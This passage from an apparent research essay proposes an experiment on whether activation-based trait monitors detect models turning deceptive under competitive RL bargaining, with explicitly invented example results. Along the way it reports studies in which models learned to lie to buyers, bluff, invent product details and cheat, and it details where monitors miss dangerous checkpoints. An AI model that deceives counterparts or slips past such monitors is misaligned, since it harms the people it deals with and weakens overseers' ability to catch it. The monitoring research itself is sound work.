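A trait reading can rise just because a model is reasoning about a related subject, such as what an opponent might do. Examples of malice and deception tend to involve enemies, suspicion and threats, so a vector built from them may also respond to those subjects. The deception probe in Among Us, for instance, responded to the word "suspicion".

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, one for deceptiveness and one for attention to opponents. If the deceptive examples also mention opponents more often than the honest ones, the trait vector might be v = (4, 3), with length 5. If a model then moves by 2 along the opponent dimension but becomes no more deceptive, its reading rises by (4 × 0 + 3 × 2)/5 = 1.2. If the honest examples mentioned opponents just as often, the vector would be (4, 0) and the reading wouldn't change.

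The simplest precaution is therefore to match the examples. The honest answers should include plenty of frank warnings about dishonest landlords and hard bargainers, so that the two groups differ in honesty but not in subject. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) does this for five personality traits. It looks for SAE features that separate high-trait from low-trait answers in matched situations, then paraphrases the answers to see whether the difference remains. The gap for agreeableness barely changed, from 157 to 160, but the gap for neuroticism, the tendency to worry, fell from 274 to 151. Nearly half of the neuroticism feature's apparent sensitivity may have come from wording, and neuroticism is the trait of the five most closely tied to threats.

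Gilg and colleagues used another check that a developer could copy. They trained a second probe to predict the same preferences from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into numbers representing its content. This probe scored harmful tasks 3.23 points below harmless ones when the model acted as the assistant. With the evil persona, it still scored them 1.01 points lower, while the probe on Gemma's own activations reversed. The content of the conversation therefore didn't account for the reversal, at least as far as the encoder could represent it. The encoder could respond to prompts, since its readings of true and false statements reversed when a prompt told the model to lie.

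If a text encoder showed the same rise in deceptiveness as the game-trained model's activations, the developer could look for the cause in the text. But the encoder can't help explain a difference between the game-trained model and a comparison model when both process the same text, because its scores will be identical. The game-trained model might still respond more strongly to any hint of a rival.

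In that case the developer can build a vector t for attention to opponents, using only honest text, and remove it from the trait vector:

v′ = v − [(v · t) / ‖t‖²] t

With v = (4, 3) and t = (0, 1), this gives v′ = (4, 0), as if the examples had been matched. A rise along v that disappears along v′ probably comes from wariness. This would fit a model that has learned to expect selfishness from others, which Sun and Zhang's vectors partly separate from the model's own selfishness. The subtraction can also remove too much. Real malice is usually directed at someone, so a model that had become hostile to rivals might show much of the change along t. The developer would then have to read some of the conversations with the highest readings along t to see whether the model was warning users about other people or helping to exploit those people.

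## How a game-trained model could be tested

Remedies exist for many of these problems, but nobody seems to have combined them in a study of competitive training. The experiment proposed here would do so, and its invented results show how the analysis would work. The closest study, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, leaves RL as an open question. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a similar sequence for harmful fine-tuning, with internal measures and behavior tracked together and compared with matched harmless runs before intervening.

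### Four kinds of training run

The game should be one where deception increases the model's reward without anyone asking for it. Bargaining over a used car is a good candidate. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Qwen3-8B agents trained with RL to maximize their own gains became more deceptive, even though the reward didn't mention deception and a penalty kept them close to the original model. When one model learned both roles through self-play, the bargaining settled into a one-sided pattern that reduced the total gains. It would be simpler to train only the seller, with a fixed copy of the starting model as the buyer.

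Suppose the car is worth $4,000 to the seller and $5,000 to the buyer. At a price P, the seller gains P − 4,000 and the buyer gains 5,000 − P. The competitive reward is the seller's gain minus the buyer's:

(P − 4,000) − (5,000 − P) = 2P − 9,000

Each dollar that a lie adds to the price raises this reward by two. The shared reward is the sum of the two gains, which is 1,000 at any price, so raising the price with a lie doesn't increase it. If a hidden fault makes the car worth only $3,000 to the buyer, a sale produces a combined loss of 1,000, and a seller with the shared reward gets the highest reward by revealing the fault.

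Every run starts from the same model and differs in its training and random seed.

| Training | Seeds | If only the competitive runs change, the cause isn't just |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, competitive reward | 5 | – |
| Bargaining, shared reward | 10 | the subject, the seller's role or the format |
| RL on math problems | 10 | RL in general |
| Supervised training on competitive transcripts | 5 | practice at writing the same text |

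The transcripts are necessary because sellers with a shared reward will probably lie less than competitive sellers, so a difference between the two groups could come from the reward or from the lies in the text. The transcripts should come from the competitive runs. Liu and colleagues used 25,000 game transcripts from Qwen3-32B for their supervised comparison, but that is a larger model, and its tendencies would confound the result here.

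The math runs are a useful control only if they don't also teach dishonesty. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that whether RL with checkable rewards taught a model to bluff depended largely on whether a bluff earned more than the expected reward of an honest attempt, which is the reward for success times the chance of success. In one run where bluffing started with a slight advantage, the model was only 29 percent honest at step 80 but 83 percent honest by step 100. A developer should therefore choose problems on which honest attempts have a clearly higher expected reward than bluffs, and test the control runs for honesty during training as well as at the end.

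Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a convenient starting model, because Liu and colleagues have trained it on games and *Trait-space Monitoring* has tracked its trait directions. It also dates from 2024, before RL on checkable tasks became a standard part of post-training. Wu and Tang chose models from that year so that earlier RL wouldn't confound their results.

All the runs should use the same training method, either LoRA or training all the weights. In *Trait-space Monitoring*, activations drifted over roughly 60 steps with LoRA, but finished drifting within 10 steps when training changed all the weights. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs then missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. Competitive training might also change the model more than math training does, so the developer should compare checkpoints that have moved equally far from the starting model as well as checkpoints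 from the same step.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

Each run lasts 300 steps and saves a checkpoint every 25 steps, for a total of 12. At each checkpoint, the developer takes readings on three kinds of text.

The main measurement uses fixed conversations, with answers that the starting model wrote before training, so that only the changed weights can affect the result. Most of the conversations cover ordinary topics such as taxes and code. Some should resemble the game, such as haggling for a user or reviewing a rival's offer, because Dubiński and colleagues found misbehavior that appeared only in contexts resembling the training data.

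The developer also takes readings on new answers that each checkpoint writes to the same questions, to separate changes in what the model writes from changes in how it processes text.

The developer can check the deceptiveness direction on a fixed set of bargaining scenarios, half in which the seller is hiding a fault in the car and half in which the car is sound. The direction should separate a seller's lies from the same seller's true statements. If it stops doing so during training, the developer should put little weight on its readings from tax conversations. The developer should also record the seller's claims and prices, because the models that Sun and Zhang steered sometimes sounded more forgiving while acting less forgivingly.

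The alarm uses trait directions extracted from the starting model. Re-extracting them at every checkpoint shows whether the original directions still fit the model. A rise along only the original or only the re-extracted direction needs an explanation before it counts as evidence of a character shift. The extraction prompts need to stay the same throughout. When *Trait-space Monitoring* paraphrased them, the monitors still ranked checkpoints almost as well, but the share of dangerous checkpoints they missed at the old threshold rose from 1.8 to 8.8 percent.

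Control directions show whether a rise is related to character. Some should represent irrelevant qualities, such as formality, humor or verbosity. When *Trait-space Monitoring* replaced its seven trait directions with seven irrelevant ones, the monitors missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints. With random directions, they missed 43.9 percent. Random directions are a weak control on their own because activations vary mostly along a few directions, which a random one will usually miss. A harder test is to shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the original answers and compute a direction from the shuffled groups. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used both random and shuffled controls to check their steering.

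RL can also cause damage unrelated to character. In some of Liu and colleagues' self-play runs, models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps. Wang and colleagues found that o3-mini became less coherent late in training, and analyzed the latest checkpoint at which less than 5 percent of its answers were incoherent. The same limit would work here for both the internal readings and the behavioral tests.

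### Setting the alarm threshold

False alarms become more likely with each additional trait, layer or checkpoint checked. Five traits, four layers and 12 checkpoints give 240 readings per run, which at the 5 percent level would produce 12 false alarms on average. Choosing one layer in advance leaves 60 readings, but the chance of at least one false alarm would still be about 95 percent if the readings were independent.

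Dividing the 5 percent by the number of readings would prevent this, but it would make the alarm too insensitive, because the readings are far from independent. Consecutive checkpoints share most of their weights, and the traits overlap. It is better to set the threshold from the control runs. At each checkpoint, the average shift along each of the five trait directions is measured in standard deviations of the starting model's readings across conversations. A shift counts as positive if it goes in the worrying direction, which for sycophancy means either direction. The trait index is the largest of the five shifts, and the threshold is the highest trait index that any calibration run reaches at any checkpoint.

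Each calibration run has the same 60 chances to produce a high reading as a new run does, so the threshold already allows for multiple checks. If a new harmless run varies in the same way as n calibration runs, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak. The chance that the new run sets off the alarm is therefore

1 / (n + 1)

Ten calibration runs give a false-alarm rate of about 9 percent per run, and a rate of 5 percent would take 19.

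The developer uses five of the shared-reward runs and five of the math runs for calibration, and reserves the other ten runs of these two kinds to test the false-alarm rate. The transcript runs are also left out of the calibration, because learning from text full of lies might itself change the model's character. The developer fixes the threshold before taking any readings from the competitive runs. If the model starts to misbehave during a calibration run, that run no longer counts as harmless, and the developer has to replace it with another.

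This threshold detects unusual movement, which isn't necessarily harmful. *Trait-space Monitoring* instead trained its monitors on both safe and misaligned checkpoints, so they could use the pattern across all seven traits. A single evil persona vector performed much worse, with false alarms on 25.5 percent of safe checkpoints. But when the calibration data included no harmful advice or reckless behavior, three of the four models had almost no misaligned checkpoints for training the monitors, which missed 68 percent of the dangerous checkpoints overall. No one has examples of character shifts caused by competitive games, so the first study has to work without them.

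### A fair comparison with behavior

Lead time depends as much on the behavioral test as on the internal reading, because almost any monitor will seem to detect a shift early if the behavioral test is weak. In El and Zou's sales task, training on winning pitches raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. To detect a rise of that size 80 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer needs about 6,700 answers from each version of the model. The behavioral test would therefore use 7,000 answers at each checkpoint. The internal readings would get the same amount of money, which would cover many more conversations because the model only has to process existing text.

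The tests also need to be broad. They could start from the wider set Wang and colleagues used and add checks for false claims of having tested code and for misleading statements on a user's behalf. They should also include a graded measure, such as Nadaf's log-probability margin applied to fixed honest and dishonest answers. This measure might rise as early as the projection does.

The behavioral alarm uses the same rule as the internal one. It goes off when the number of bad answers exceeds the highest number at any checkpoint of any calibration run. Both alarms therefore have the same expected false-alarm rate. If the rates differed, the comparison would favor the more sensitive alarm, because an alarm that goes off at the first checkpoint of every run always has a long lead.

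### Calculating the lead time

Let T(alarm) be the first step at which the trait index exceeds its threshold, and T(behavior) the first step at which the behavioral alarm goes off. Then

lead time = T(behavior) − T(alarm)

A positive lead time means that the internal alarm came first.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. The highest trait index in the ten calibration runs is 0.21, and the highest number of bad answers is 21 out of 7,000. One competitive run, Run A, gives these results in the middle of training:

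| Step | 100 | 125 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait index | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Bad answers | 14 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 29 | 41 |

The trait index passes 0.21 at step 125 and the number of bad answers passes 21 at step 200, so the lead time is 75 steps. All five competitive runs set off the internal alarm:

| Run | Internal alarm | Behavioral alarm | Lead time |
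|---|---|---|---|
| A | 125 | 200 | +75 |
| B | 150 | 175 | +25 |
| C | 175 | 175 | 0 |
| D | 225 | 200 | −25 |
| E | 150 | none by step 300 | unknown |

None of the five transcript runs sets off the alarm. Of the ten control runs kept out of the calibration, one sets it off. This math run reaches 0.24 at step 200, but its behavior never changes. The measured false-alarm rate is therefore 10 percent, close to the expected 9 percent, although with only ten runs the true rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

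The evidence that competitive training moves the trait index is strong. If the five competitive runs were no different from the ten calibration runs, the chance that all five would have higher peaks than all ten is 1 in 3,003, because there are 3,003 ways to choose five runs out of 15. The chance that the highest of the 15 peaks would come from a competitive run is one in three, so a single alarm would have been weak evidence.

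The evidence for early warning is much weaker. The mean lead time in Runs A to D is 18.75 steps, but a reading could have crossed its threshold at any point since the previous checkpoint, so each lead time is uncertain by up to 25 steps. Runs B, C and D are all consistent with no lead, so the positive average depends on Run A. Leaving out Run E also affects the average. If its behavior changed at step 325, its lead time would be 175 steps. If no change ever appeared, either the alarm was false or the tests missed the change.

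The published results for supervised fine-tuning look similar. In 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm in *Trait-space Monitoring* came before the behavioral change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. On average, the alarm came 0.4 steps earlier, with checkpoints every 10 steps. The behavioral test used only 72 questions at each checkpoint, each asked once, and about five misaligned answers were enough for the model to count as dangerous. A larger test might have detected the change before the monitor did.

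That study's monitors raised five alarms at checkpoints where behavior was still below the danger line, but all five came from runs that later crossed it. They were early warnings for those runs, and count as false alarms only if each checkpoint is scored separately. None of the 12 runs that stayed harmless set off an alarm, though this is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 22 percent per run.

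### Four possible outcomes

In run A, the reading moves before behavior outside the game changes, which is the result a developer hopes for. Before treating the reading as a warning of a character shift, the developer should check where the bad answers occur. If they occur only when the model haggles on a user's behalf, the shift is limited to that context. The developer should also check the control directions, because if formality had risen as much as deceptiveness, the alarm might have detected only a large change to the model.

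Run E, in which the reading rose without a change in behavior, is harder to interpret. The reading may have risen only because the model learned to expect dishonest buyers. The shared-reward runs don't rule this out, because players in those games have less reason to distrust each other. But the behavioral tests may have missed a real change, as the main misalignment test did with the GPT-4o model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat. The developer can continue the training, test the model in situations closer to the game, and examine the conversations in which the reading rose most. If none of this reveals misbehavior, the run counts as a false alarm only for the situations tested.

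If the model's behavior changed but the reading didn't, the monitor would have failed, and the other measurements could help explain why. If a re-extracted direction shows a rise and the original doesn't, the model now represents the trait differently. If only the highest 1 percent of readings rose, the model may be taking on a bad role in a few conversations. A flat reading on every version suggests that the model doesn't represent what it is doing as deception. It might have found a justification, or picked up a habit of adding plausible details, like the seller in El and Zou's experiment that invented a silicone watch case.

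If neither the reading nor the behavior changes, the developer first has to check that the model learned the game. When Zhang and colleagues based training only on wins in One Night Werewolf, a short form of Werewolf, the average reward stayed close to its starting level. The trained seller should earn clearly more than the starting model against the same buyers, and should lie more about faults. If it does both and nothing changes elsewhere, the most natural interpretation is that it became a better bargainer and kept its character, at least within the range of the tests.

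### Steering as a test of cause

In Run A, the rise in the trait index could be a side effect of whatever made the model less honest. To find out, the developer can undo the rise and see whether the behavior improves. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steer with

new activation = old activation + cμ · v/‖v‖

where v/‖v‖ is the trait direction scaled to length 1 and μ is the average length of the activations in the model being steered. The same c then means a push of the same relative size in any model. Here the developer should choose c so that the push is as large as the shift that training caused. A much stronger push might change behavior even if the original shift had no effect.

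To continue the invented example, suppose the starting model gives 12 bad answers out of 7,000 and Run A gives 84 by step 300. Subtracting the shift from Run A's activations reduces the number to 30, while subtracting an equally large shift along a label-shuffled direction reduces it only to 81. Subtracting the actual shift therefore removes 54 of the 72 additional bad answers, or 75 percent. The developer should also check that the steered model still answers ordinary questions well, and discard the result if more than 10 percent of its answers are incoherent, the limit Wang and colleagues used.

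The opposite test adds the shift to the starting model. If this raises its bad answers only from 12 to 33, the shift alone produces 21 of the 72 additional bad answers, or 29 percent. The two results are compatible because the shift may be needed for most of the misbehavior but not enough without other things the model learned, such as which lies buyers believe. For Run E, adding a somewhat larger shift could show what kind of behavior the direction promotes, and so what the tests should look for.

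A stronger test repeats the competitive training while holding the projection at its original level. If the model still becomes dishonest outside the game, the shift in projection wasn't necessary for the dishonesty, though it may still have contributed in the original run. Wu and Tang found something similar when they removed the shortcut direction during training and their models still learned to cheat. Such a run can't also be used to measure lead time, because its projection is no longer an independent check.
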